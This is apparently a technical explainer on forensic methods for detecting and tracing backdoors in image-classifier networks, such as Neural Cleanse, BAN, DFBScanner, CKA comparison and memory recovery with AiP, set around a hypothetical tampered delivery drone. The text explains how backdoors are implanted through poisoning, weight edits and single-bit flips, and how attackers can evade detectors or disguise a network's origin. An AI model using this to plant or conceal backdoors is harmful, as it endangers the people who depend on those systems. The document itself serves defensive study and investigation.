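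A mismatch shows that the training images differed from the investigator's, but the difference may not come from tampering. If the manufacturer trained the drone on pictures of snow-covered helipads and the investigator's pictures were all taken in summer, neurons that respond to snow may stand out. The investigator can look at the images that most activate a flagged neuron, or generate an image that strongly activates it, to get an idea of what differed.

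Batch normalisation's stored averages don't always contain a trace of the backdoor. An attacker who edits the weights directly doesn't train the model on poisoned images, so those images never affect the averages. Further training on clean images can overwrite the averages, and many vision transformers don't use batch normalisation.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts with the network's labels instead of its neurons. Getting a network without a backdoor to classify a picture of a pond as a helipad should require changing a large part of the picture. If the network has a backdoor to "helipad", a change about the size of the trigger is enough, and the same change works on pictures of ponds, roads and people.

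For each label *t*, they search for a mask *m* and a pattern *Δ* that turn a clean picture *x* into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it completely. Using gradients, the search minimises

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · Σ|m|

over the clean pictures. The first term is large when the network *f* doesn't assign the altered pictures to *t*, and the second grows with the size of the change. The method adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the pictures receive label *t*. It needs only the network and some clean pictures, so an investigator can also apply it to a network recovered from a device.

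The search produces a pattern for every label, even in a clean network. To decide whether a pattern is unusually small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the pattern sizes from their median. The following sizes are invented.

| Label | Size of smallest change | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helipad | 18 | 57 | **3.5** |
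| Car park | 64 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Road | 70 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Roof | 75 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Lawn | 80 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Pond | 88 | 13 | 0.8 |
| Person | 95 | 20 | 1.2 |

The median size is 75 and the median distance is 11. Multiplying 11 by 1.4826 gives 16.3, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a bell curve. The anomaly index is each label's distance divided by 16.3. The method counts a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its change is smaller than the median, so it flags "helipad". An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the extreme value inflates it, which would put helipad only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean.

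Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks for digits, traffic signs and faces, along with their clean versions. The index was above 3 for all the backdoored networks and below 2 for all the clean ones. The test is small, and two of the backdoored networks share a clean version.

They wrongly interpret an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7% that the network is infected. The 99.7% is the share of a normal distribution that lies within three standard deviations of the mean, so it describes how labels without a backdoor vary. The probability that someone tampered with the network also depends on how common tampering is.

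The bell curve isn't a reliable guide to false alarms either. Under a bell curve, about 2.3% of labels without a backdoor would fall below the cut-off, or 29 in a face network with 1,283 labels. The method wrongly flagged 23 labels in the backdoored version of that network but none in the clean version. Measuring how often the method raises a false alarm requires tests on many clean networks.

An investigator can also use the reconstructed pattern to find the neurons that carry the backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, Wang and colleagues identified the neurons in the penultimate layer most closely tied to the backdoor. Their average activation was 43 for clean pictures, 304 with the attacker's trigger and 270 with the reconstructed one. This works even when the reconstructed pattern doesn't look like the attacker's trigger. In two face networks, the reconstructed pattern appeared in a different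 place and was less than a sixth the size of the trigger.

The search can also find something other than the trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network a backdoor that made it classify pictures containing a yellow rectangle as "airplane". In 40% of attempts, Neural Cleanse produced a pattern that probably represented a wing. In another of their experiments, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers.

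The method wasn't designed to detect enhancement tampering. Wang and colleagues' definition of a backdoor excludes teaching a network to mislabel one person's face. If the drone's owner labelled photographs of the victim as helipads, there may be no small patch that makes the network label a pond as a helipad, so the method may find nothing.

### Disturbing all the neurons at once

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines trigger reconstruction with information from the neurons. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias, the constant added to its weighted sum, by 1 + ξ. It chooses δ and ξ, within a fixed limit, to make the network misclassify clean pictures as badly as possible. The errors spread over many classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored one the changes also affect the backdoor neurons, so the network gives many pictures the attacker's label.

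The results varied between repeated searches, so Xu and colleagues added a mask over the activations *a* that feed the final layer. They find it by minimising

loss(a · m) − loss(a · (1 − m)) + λ · Σ|m|

The mask separates the activations that the network needs to classify clean pictures correctly from those that lead to wrong answers. The last term keeps the mask small, since it would otherwise cover almost everything. The method then disturbs the neurons and passes only the second group of activations to the final layer. If most pictures now receive the same label, it reports a backdoor to that label.

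They tested BAN on 300 backdoored and 60 clean CIFAR-10 networks, divided equally among three architectures. They compared it with Neural Cleanse and with an improved version of BTI-DBF, a 2024 method that also separates the two groups of activations. Each row of the table covers 60 networks and shows how many each method flagged.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Improved BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
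| Patch | 56 | 53 | 59 |
| Translucent overlay | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| Slight warping | 34 | 48 | 59 |
| Different pattern for each picture | 0 | 54 | 59 |
| Subtle colour reduction | 9 | 50 | 58 |
| None (clean networks) | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse detects patch and overlay triggers about as well as the newer methods, but it misses most triggers that don't add a fixed pattern. BAN found 290 of the 300 backdoored networks and raised no false alarms on the 60 clean ones, though with so few clean networks its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 5%.

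BAN correctly classified 97.2% of the networks, clean and backdoored combined, and the improved BTI-DBF correctly classified 86.4%. The difference is 10.8 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives 9.99%. BAN was also faster, because it doesn't search each label separately. It took 56 seconds instead of 77 on CIFAR-10, and 19 minutes instead of 97 on a dataset with 200 classes.

### Reading only the final layer's weights

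*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DFBScanner, which uses only the weights and constants that turn penultimate activations into class scores, so it needs no pictures or activations.

A backdoor can show up there because of how training works. When the network sees a poisoned picture labelled *t*, training changes the weights of class *t* by

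η · (1 − p_t) · a

where η is the size of the training step, p_t is the probability the network currently gives to *t*, and *a* is the picture's list of activations. If η is 0.1, p_t is 0.2 and the activations are 0, 3 and 1, the three weights grow by 0, 0.24 and 0.08. Over many poisoned pictures, the weights from neurons that respond to the trigger can become unusually large.

An earlier method used only each class's average weight. Yu and colleagues found that this isn't enough, since some attacks mainly raise the class's constant or change the spread of its weights. They defined 62 indicators, including averages, spreads, lengths and angles between classes. DFBScanner averages a selection of these into one score per class, then compares the list of scores with the average list from clean networks. If they differ too much, it reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score.

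Yu and colleagues built 5,124 backdoored networks with 12 architectures. The main test used 4,320 of these and 382 clean networks. DFBScanner found 97.2% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean networks. The 0.95% false-alarm rate in the abstract comes from a smaller test with 210 clean networks. A scan takes about a millisecond.

In the smaller test, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 13.8% of the clean networks. Yu and colleagues report a detection rate of 45.3%, but their results for the four image collections add up to 58.3%. Both figures are far below its perfect score in 2019, largely because many of the newer attacks don't use patches.

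### What activations add

Activations may still be worth studying even though DFBScanner finds 97% of backdoors in a millisecond from the final layer's weights, because it needs many other networks for calibration. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose its indicators and thresholds, using the same architectures and image collections as in the tests. DFBScanner compares networks class by class, so the clean networks also need the same list of classes as the suspect network. An investigator who has a drone with a home-trained classifier, but no training images, would have to guess how to build these networks.

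Neural Cleanse avoids part of this problem by comparing a single network's labels with one another. It still needs a threshold, and Yu and colleagues found that the best threshold varied with the architecture and the images.

Some of DFBScanner's indicators also depend on the absolute size of the weights. The sizes of weights and activations can both change without affecting the network's predictions.

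The biggest difference is what an investigator learns. DFBScanner might report a backdoor to "helipad", but it can't show whether the trigger is a badge, a sticker or a red jacket. With a reconstructed pattern, the investigator can search the drone's footage for the trigger and check whether the neurons that respond to the pattern were active on the frame where the drone released its parcel. Investigators can therefore use a quick scan of the weights to decide which networks to examine, and use activations to find out what a suspicious network reacts to.

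### Locating a neuron, repairing a network, proving intent

An investigator can test whether a neuron carries a backdoor by switching it off and seeing whether the trigger still works. Zheng and colleagues measure how much the network's error on triggered pictures falls when they remove the neuron. The investigator doesn't have the attacker's trigger but can use a reconstructed one. The opposite test keeps only the suspected neurons. Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked when they set all but the top 1% of neurons in the penultimate layer to zero.

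Repairing a network doesn't require finding these neurons. In the face network from *Fine-Pruning*, brief retraining on clean pictures alone reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. Xu and colleagues retrained five backdoored networks while disturbing their neurons, which reduced the average rate from 99% to 2%. Retraining is useful to an owner who wants a safe drone, but it destroys evidence, so an investigator should only try it on a copy. Without a trigger, the investigator also can't tell whether retraining removed a backdoor or there never was one.

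Finding a backdoor-like neuron doesn't prove that someone planted it, since it may belong to a natural trojan. When Liu, Lee and colleagues scanned 30 downloaded networks of unknown history, at least one behaved suspiciously, but this behavior alone couldn't show whether anyone had tampered with it. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that extends their approach, proposes comparing features to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones.

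The pattern's appearance can help the investigator judge whether someone planted it. If a patch of grey concrete makes the classifier label every picture a helipad, the classifier could easily have learned that from ordinary training photographs. It would be much harder to explain the logo on the victim's work badge that way, although the investigator would still have to find out who put it there.

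## Comparing a suspect network with a reference

An investigator who finds a neuron that behaves like part of a backdoor can compare the network with a copy of the maker's original to help determine whether the neuron already behaved that way when the drone left the factory. But "the drone still runs the maker's network" could mean that the two files are identical, that the drone's network was produced by further training the maker's, or that the two networks classify pictures the same way. One of these claims can be true without the others.

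| Network on the drone | Same file as the original | Descends from the original | Behaves alike on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy converted to another file format | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy with a backdoor added | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maker's update with snow-covered helipads | No | Yes | Mostly |
| New network trained on the same pictures | No | No | Mostly |

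The harmless conversion and the backdoored copy have the same answers in every column.

### Identical files

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short string of bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the drone's model file and a trusted original have the same hash, the two networks are identical, so comparing their activations would add nothing, but the match doesn't show that the original was clean.

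Dehghantanha and Homayoun include hashing and signing the weights among the steps for preserving evidence. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) considered hashes more reliable than watermarks, which an attacker can tamper with or forge. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical watermark as a set of slightly altered pictures that the maker trains the network to label in a specific way. A backdoor works the same way, so a backdoor scan could flag the maker's watermark.

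A different hash shows only that at least one bit of the file differs. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, so comparing hashes doesn't reveal the size, location or purpose of the change. The cause may be trivial. Edwards and colleagues point out that a model file can hold the weights alone or the whole model, and that some software converts between formats. Baggili and Behzadan mention cosmic rays, which can flip bits in memory. But a small change can still be harmful, since ONEFLIP implants a backdoor by flipping one bit.

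To find out what changed, the investigator can extract the weights from both files and compare them layer by layer. They should also compare the architectures. Reese and colleagues consider backdoors built into the architecture easier to discover than those hidden in the weights, because any departure from a well-known design needs a justification.

### Fingerprint images

If the drone accepts pictures but doesn't let the investigator read its weights, fingerprint images can partly replace a hash. These are pictures chosen so that even a slight change to the weights noticeably alters the network's output. Someone with the trusted original uses gradients to find them, looking for pictures *x* with a large value of

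Σ_w (∂s(x)/∂w)²

where s(x) is a class score and the sum runs over the weights. In the final layer, the derivative of a score with respect to a weight is simply the activation that the weight multiplies. Suppose a picture gives two penultimate neurons activations of 0 and 3. Raising the first neuron's weight by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged, while raising the second neuron's weight by 0.1 adds 0.3. A good set of fingerprint images therefore activates as many neurons as possible. If the drone returns only labels, the pictures should also lie close to a boundary between classes, so that a small change in the scores changes the label.

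The investigator records the original network's outputs for these pictures and compares them with the drone's. A difference larger than rounding error shows that the network changed. Matching outputs are weaker evidence of an unchanged network than matching hashes, because a change may not affect these pictures, and an attacker who knows which pictures are used can retrain the network to give the same outputs for them. As with a changed hash, the investigator can't tell from a mismatch why the network was changed, since the maker's snow update would also cause one.

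Fingerprint images could also help with classifiers that run on a provider's servers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers can update a model silently, and they list proving which version was running as an open problem. If the classifier's outputs on these images were recorded before an incident, different outputs afterward would at least show that the model had changed.

### Why neurons don't match by position

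If no original survives, the investigator can train a reference network with the same architecture on similar pictures. But neuron 212 in this network will usually not correspond to neuron 212 in the drone's network.

Training starts from random weights, so the same neuron may come to detect helipad markings in one network and water in another. Training also usually uses the pictures in a random order, and each step depends on the weights from the previous step. Even with the same starting weights and picture order, the results can differ, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of addition. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and training can amplify the small differences.

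The neurons within a layer are also interchangeable. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. The 512 penultimate neurons of the parcel drone's network can be arranged in more than 10^1166 equivalent ways, and training doesn't favour any of them.

An investigator can try to match neurons by what they respond to. They run the same pictures through both networks, correlate the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other, and pair the neurons with the highest correlations. This works if each network has a single neuron for helipad markings, but one network may use three neurons for what the other does with one.

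In a fine-tuned copy, positions usually correspond to those in the original, because retraining starts from the existing weights and tends to change them only slightly. Correlating the weights of two networks position by position is therefore also a test of descent. The final layer of the parcel drone's network has 512 × 97 = 49,664 weights, and the correlation between two unrelated lists of that length is typically within about 0.005 of zero. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore strong evidence that one network descends from the other or that both descend from the same public model. A low correlation is less conclusive, since someone who wants to hide a network's origin can shuffle its neurons without affecting its outputs.

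### Centred kernel alignment

It is possible to compare whole layers without pairing their neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. It measures whether pictures with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

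*X* contains the reference network's activations, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, and *Y* contains the suspect's. The investigator first subtracts each column's mean from its entries. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Both networks must process the same pictures, but they can have different numbers of neurons, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains.

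Here is an invented example with four pictures and two neurons per network.

| Picture | Reference | Clean network, trained separately | Tampered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helipad | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Car park | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Pond | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Person | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **2, 2** |

The clean network has the same neurons as the reference in the opposite order. If we compare the two networks position by position, their activations differ for the car park and the pond. For CKA, the entries of YᵀX are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so the numerator, which is the sum of their squares, is 32. The two terms in the denominator are both √32, so their product is also 32 and CKA is 1.

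In the tampered network, the person image produces the same activations as the helipad image. The entries of YᵀX are now 2, −2, −2 and 2, so the numerator, the sum of their squares, is 16. The two factors in the denominator are √32 and √20, and CKA falls to 0.63.

CKA also stays the same if all of a network's activations double or if its neurons are rotated, meaning that each is replaced by a mixture of several in a way that preserves the distances between pictures. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure shouldn't stay the same under every reversible linear mixture of neurons. Such a measure can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are pictures, provided that no picture's activations are a linear combination of the others'. For example, it couldn't tell apart two 512-neuron layers using 300 photographs. CKA could identify corresponding layers in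 networks trained from different random starting points, which earlier measures failed to do.

Subtracting the means prevents a large constant in the activations from making unrelated layers look alike. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) found that, on one task, alignment without centring tended to be higher when accuracy was lower.

### When CKA misleads

The score depends heavily on the pictures. If none of them show the victim, the tampered network in the example has the same activations as the reference, so CKA is 1. Including the victim may not help much. Suppose the investigator has 100 pictures each of helipads, car parks, ponds and other people, all with unchanged activations, and one picture of the victim, whose activations change from 0, 0 to 2, 2. CKA is then 0.99, and ordinary differences between two clean networks could easily lower it more than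 the tampering does.

Too few pictures inflate the score. If the activations of two networks with *p* neurons each were independent random noise, their CKA on *n* pictures would be about p/(p + n). For 512 neurons, that is 0.84 with 100 pictures and 0.09 with 5,000. Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator of the quantity on which CKA is based, and this estimator should be used when pictures are scarce.

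CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of twenty others. Deleting those twenty directions removes two thirds of the total variance, but CKA between the original and the reduced activations is still √(100/120), or 0.91. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed an intuitive test of its sensitivity to such deletions. This is a serious weakness for detecting backdoors, because a neuron that hardly varies on clean pictures contributes almost nothing to the score.

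The score is therefore an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports that researchers have made CKA take preset values while barely changing what a network does. An attacker might do the same. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and tests whether the combination still works. The paper found CKA harder to interpret than stitching because CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

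*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) found in experiments that drastically changing a single picture's activations could push two measures based on each picture's nearest neighbours close to zero. Using ordinary distances to find the neighbours prevented this in the main test, but not in every case.

### A routine update or a malicious one

The maker's snow update and enhancement tampering both add unfamiliar pictures to the "helipad" class, so they are likely to change the same layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different image collections have similar early layers but different later ones. *ContraSim* (2023) cites a related result for language models, in which fine-tuning changed the top layers most. A change in a drone's late layers therefore doesn't help to distinguish tampering from the update.

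The investigator can learn more by checking which pictures now produce different activations. Neurons usually keep their positions in fine-tuned copies, so the investigator can follow one neuron through several versions. The values below are invented mean activations for a neuron that raises the "helipad" score.

| Pictures | Original | Maker's update | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helipads in summer | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
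| Helipads in snow | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| People | 0.2 | 0.3 | **2.2** |

When compared only with the original, the drone's network differs on both snow and people. The maker's update explains the difference on snow but not the one on people.

A response to people could still have an innocent cause. For example, the owner may have retrained the drone's network on photographs of helipads with ground crew standing on them. The investigator can test this by repeating the retraining the owner describes and checking whether the same response appears. If someone at the maker tampered with the update itself, the drone's network and the reference will match exactly, as will their hashes, so comparing them will not reveal the tampering.

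### Why one reference is not enough

Clean networks differ from one another, so in the jersey-number case a suspect network could have more neurons for the victim's number than one clean network and fewer than another. Even a clean suspect will score higher than a single comparable reference half the time.

With *k* clean references, the chance that a clean suspect scores higher than all of them is 1/(k + 1), assuming that the same process produced the suspect and the references and that no scores tie. That is 5% for 19 references and 1% for 99. To be 95% confident that a fixed threshold wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean networks, an investigator would need to test it on about 300 clean networks with no false alarms.

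These reference networks also have to resemble the suspect network as it was before any tampering. If the owner started from a public model, the references should start from the same model. They should include networks that have had plausible innocent updates, since otherwise the test may detect retraining rather than tampering. If the investigator has to guess how the owner trained the drone's classifier, the accuracy of the estimated false-alarm rate depends on that guess.

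Baggili and Behzadan explain that such a rate matters in court because, under the Daubert guidelines, US courts consider whether a procedure has a known error rate, alongside testing, peer review and general acceptance. A clean population can show only how often the method raises a false alarm. Measuring how often it detects tampering requires tampered networks, and the likelihood ratio combines the two rates.

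### Learning from thousands of networks

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a classifier to distinguish clean networks from tampered ones. They built 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks for the same task as the suspect network. For each backdoored network, they chose a trigger and a target label at random and poisoned some training pictures, adding the trigger either as a patch or as a translucent overlay on the whole picture. They then fed ten query pictures to each network and joined its outputs into one list, which contains 100 numbers when the task has ten classes. They trained a small second network, the meta-classifier, to predict from this list whether a network had a backdoor.

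The queries start as random noise. During training, gradients adjust them together with the meta-classifier's weights, so that they become the images on which clean and backdoored networks differ most. Fingerprint images, by contrast, are meant to reveal any change. The method uses the suspect network's outputs instead of its activations, so it needs only black-box access.

Xu, Wang and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. They also trained a version on clean networks only. The image results were as follows.

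| Images and trigger | Trained on clean and backdoored networks | Trained on clean networks only | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 99.8% | 61.6% | 92.4% |
| MNIST, overlay | 99.99% | 50% or less | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 92.0% | 64.0% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 95.5% | 73.8% | 57.2% |

Detectors trained only on clean networks performed poorly. Xu, Wang and colleagues do not establish why, but such a detector has no way to learn which differences indicate tampering. Clean networks can still be used to measure the false-alarm rate of a test designed in another way.

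The full version also detected kinds of backdoor it had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 98.9% for an attack that alters a trained network without access to the network's training data. It did worse on unfamiliar architectures, with an AUC between 81% and 90% in a test on pictures of dogs and cats, though that test had only 32 suspect networks per architecture. When the reference networks learned from a different image collection, the AUC was 83% for patches on CIFAR-10. An investigator with a home-trained drone could face both an unfamiliar architecture and a different image collection.

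An attacker who knew the meta-classifier and its queries could always evade detection by training the backdoored network to get a low score. Xu, Wang and colleagues countered this by giving the meta-classifier secret random weights and adjusting only the queries. Against attackers who knew about this version, its AUC averaged 89% across all the tasks tested, but was only 76% for overlays on CIFAR-10.

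For MNIST, preparing the reference networks and the meta-classifier took about 14 hours, but checking a suspect network then took less than three milliseconds. The method therefore suits a laboratory that examines many similar drones. However, the networks were small, and those for CIFAR-10 classified only about 61% of pictures correctly.

### TrojAI

The TrojAI programme tested detectors on a much larger scale. It began work in 2020, and by its final report in January 2026, its evaluators had produced 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. Image-classification rounds accounted for 6,790 of the 19,264, and the rest covered areas such as text, object detection and malware.

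In most rounds, the evaluators divided the networks into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two secret. Teams submitted programs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on the test set without internet access or human help. Because teams could submit about twice a day, they could gradually tune a detector to the test set without seeing it. The evaluators used the third set, the holdout, to measure this tuning. In the first image round, the training, test and holdout sets held 1,000, 100 and 100 networks.

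TrojAI originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. If a detector gives a clean network a 90% probability of having a backdoor, the penalty is 2.3; at 99.9%, it is 6.9. Early detectors often put networks on the correct side of 50%, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, so teams spent considerable time adjusting them and learned to avoid extreme values. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the networks. A high AUC therefore doesn't mean that a network with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of containing a backdoor. Even a well-calibrated score would be calibrated to a collection in which half the networks had backdoors.

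Detection performance could also depend on the attack. When the evaluators tested existing detectors on networks that screen Android apps, the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 for one way of choosing the trigger.

Reese and colleagues conclude that reconstructing the trigger was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as networks grew larger. Analysing the weights was faster, but it worked best on small networks with a reference set and much less well on large, complex ones. It was also easier when a network descended from a known clean model, because a detector could examine the difference between them, whereas trigger reconstruction worked better on networks trained from scratch. If a drone's owner fine-tuned a public model, it therefore makes sense to start by finding that model.

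The programme gradually published fewer training networks to simulate investigations with little reference material. Some later rounds provided only one clean and one backdoored example. Methods that worked in one field often failed in another and needed substantial changes. The collection was more uniform than the networks an investigator might encounter, because the evaluators left out networks that didn't meet their accuracy requirements. They might have excluded a poorly trained home-made classifier, the kind most likely to cause a false alarm.

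## Recovering the network and its activations from a device

To examine the drone's network, an investigator needs the version that was running when the drone released its parcel. The maker can supply the file it shipped, but the drone may have been running a different network, which may not be in the drone's storage.

### Why the maker's copy may be the wrong one

Some devices continue to train after they are sold. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which takes pictures of the user after a correct PIN and retrains on them. A drone that learned this way would have weights that exist nowhere else. An attacker could give that one drone a backdoor by showing it poisoned pictures, while the maker's file stayed clean.

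The stored file may also be encrypted, or the device may load its network from a server in another country. Oygenblik and colleagues cite a study of mobile apps in which about a third of the networks were protected against extraction from a running program.

Events after the accident can mislead the investigator too. An automatic update may overwrite the network, or the owner may reset the drone to its factory settings. After a reset, the file's hash would match the maker's, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the drone had flown with the original network.

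### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems. The table applies their order to the drone and omits two levels that concern chatbots and software agents.

| Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Activations in graphics memory | Until the next picture overwrites them |
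| The picture as the network received it | Usually no longer, unless the drone logs it |
| Radio traffic | Lost unless someone was recording it |
| The running program in main memory | Until the power goes off |
| Logs | Survive a power cut, if the drone keeps any |
| Stored weights | Until an update or a reset |
| Training pictures and records | Longest, but often only the developer has them |

After an incident, the investigator can usually recompute the network's activations. The same network gives the same activations for the same picture, apart from rounding, so saving the weights and the frame on which the drone released its parcel is enough. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovering the original activations "largely aspirational".

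A drone that keeps learning is an exception to this order, because its newest weights may exist only in memory and disappear when it loses power. The investigator should copy the memory before the battery runs out, and shield the drone from radio signals so that nobody can reset it remotely.

### Rebuilding a network from memory

AI Psychiatry (AiP) is a tool that finds a network in a copy of a device's memory and rebuilds it on another computer. It needs copies of the device's main memory and its graphics memory, where a network's weights are usually stored. Oygenblik and colleagues copied the main memory with LiME, a standard forensic tool, and the graphics memory with a debugging feature of Nvidia's software. A drone's maker may well have left that feature switched off.

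AiP first looks for the object that represents the network. It finds the running Python program in the operating system's list of processes, then searches the objects that Python's memory manager tracks for one with the parts every network needs, such as layers with names and shapes.

Next, AiP recovers the weights, which the program stores in arrays called tensors. Graphics memory holds these as one long run of numbers without marking where each tensor begins or ends, so AiP has to find the addresses in main memory. In one of the test networks, the first layer has the same shape as the parcel drone's, with 32 filters of 3 × 3 × 3, or 864 weights. AiP searches for a tensor of that shape whose address points to a valid part of graphics memory. It also checks that the program is still using the tensor, because memory can contain tensors that the program has released but not yet overwritten.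 In one case, AiP discarded 849 tensors that had a plausible shape but were no longer valid.

Finally, AiP creates an empty network with the same layers on the investigator's computer and fills in the recovered weights, which gives the investigator white-box access to the network.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on ordinary Linux computers, not drones, using five architectures, each in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch. AiP recovered all 30 networks, the largest with almost 95 million weights, and each recovered network had the same test accuracy as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and six hours.

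In another test, they copied the memory of two networks every five minutes during training, and AiP recovered both networks each time. They poisoned the training pictures for part of that time. After ten more minutes of training on clean pictures, the backdoor in one of the networks still worked 97.4% of the time. A drone that kept learning after the accident may therefore still contain the evidence, although brief retraining completely removed the backdoor from the face network in *Fine-Pruning*.

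Before AiP can work with a framework, someone has to describe the framework's data structures to it, and each further version needed three to five new descriptions. Georgia Tech, where AiP was developed, wrongly says in its announcement that the tool needs no specific knowledge of a network's framework or version. AiP also fails if the investigator can't copy the memory, for example because the device keeps the network in a secure enclave, a protected area that other programs can't read.

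### The traffic-sign simulation

To show why recovery matters, Oygenblik and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. They fine-tuned clean networks of two architectures on pictures of signs. In the poisoned versions, 6%, 10% or 16% of these pictures contained a trigger meant to make the network classify the sign as "speed limit". They used four kinds of trigger: a patch, a pattern, a pixel trigger and a watermark.

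They then compared two investigations. One used AEVA, a detection method that needs only black-box access. The other used AiP to recover each network, then applied Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers.

AEVA reports a backdoor if a class has an anomaly index of at least 4.0. The highest index for "speed limit" was 2.572, so AEVA missed every backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged "speed limit" in every poisoned network and nothing in the clean ones. In four of the poisoned networks, it also wrongly flagged a second class.

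Oygenblik and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse correctly found 32 backdoors, but their table lists only 24 poisoned networks and eight clean ones. The average attack success rate they report, 56.4%, is also the average over 24 networks, so the correct result is 24 out of 24.

They ruled out the four false positives because their reconstructed triggers were much larger than those for "speed limit". This was safe in the simulation, where they knew they had poisoned only one class. In a real case, a larger trigger could belong to a second backdoor.

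AEVA was also slower, taking 41 to 58 hours per network, while Neural Cleanse took about an hour and a half. The times in the table by Oygenblik and colleagues differ by a factor of 26 to 40, although they describe the difference as two orders of magnitude. White-box access helped in this comparison, but the result doesn't show that every black-box method would fail. For example, the meta-classifier of Xu, Wang and colleagues also uses only outputs, and it detected most backdoors in small networks.

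### When the backdoor hardly works

In seven of the 24 poisoned networks, the trigger worked on less than 10% of pictures. In one of those seven, it worked on only 1.3%, yet Neural Cleanse flagged that network too.

The reconstructed trigger doesn't show how well the attacker's own trigger works. Neural Cleanse tunes its pattern to work on nearly all clean pictures, even if the attacker's trigger almost never works. To find out, the investigator has to test the object found at the scene, such as a sticker on a sign, in many pictures.

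A weak backdoor can still be evidence that someone poisoned the training, since Neural Cleanse flagged none of the clean networks. It is much weaker evidence that the trigger caused the crash. The network with the 1.3% trigger misclassified 4.1% of pictures in the ordinary accuracy test, so a mistake on a sign with the trigger could easily be an ordinary error. But a low rate per picture doesn't rule out the trigger, because a car photographs a sign many times as it approaches and may need to misread it only once.

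Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that the investigator could testify that the car will misbehave 98.1% of the time when the trigger is on a sign. In their table, however, 98.1% is the network's accuracy, and its attack success rate is 98.7%. The slip makes little difference here, but another of their networks has an accuracy of 93.6% and an attack success rate of 6.1%, so the same mistake would make a trigger that rarely works appear to work almost always.

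### Recovering the code as well as the weights

AiP can rebuild a network only if the investigator's software already has the code for each type of layer, but makers often add their own layers to a public network. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, February 2026) presents a tool called ZEN that also recovers this code.

Their example is a drone with a customised network. AiP recovers its 34 layers and 9.3 million weights, but not the instructions for what the custom layers do with them. ZEN handles this in four steps:

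1. It collects the compiled Python code in the drone's memory, 59,054 functions in all, and keeps the 342 that belong to the network.
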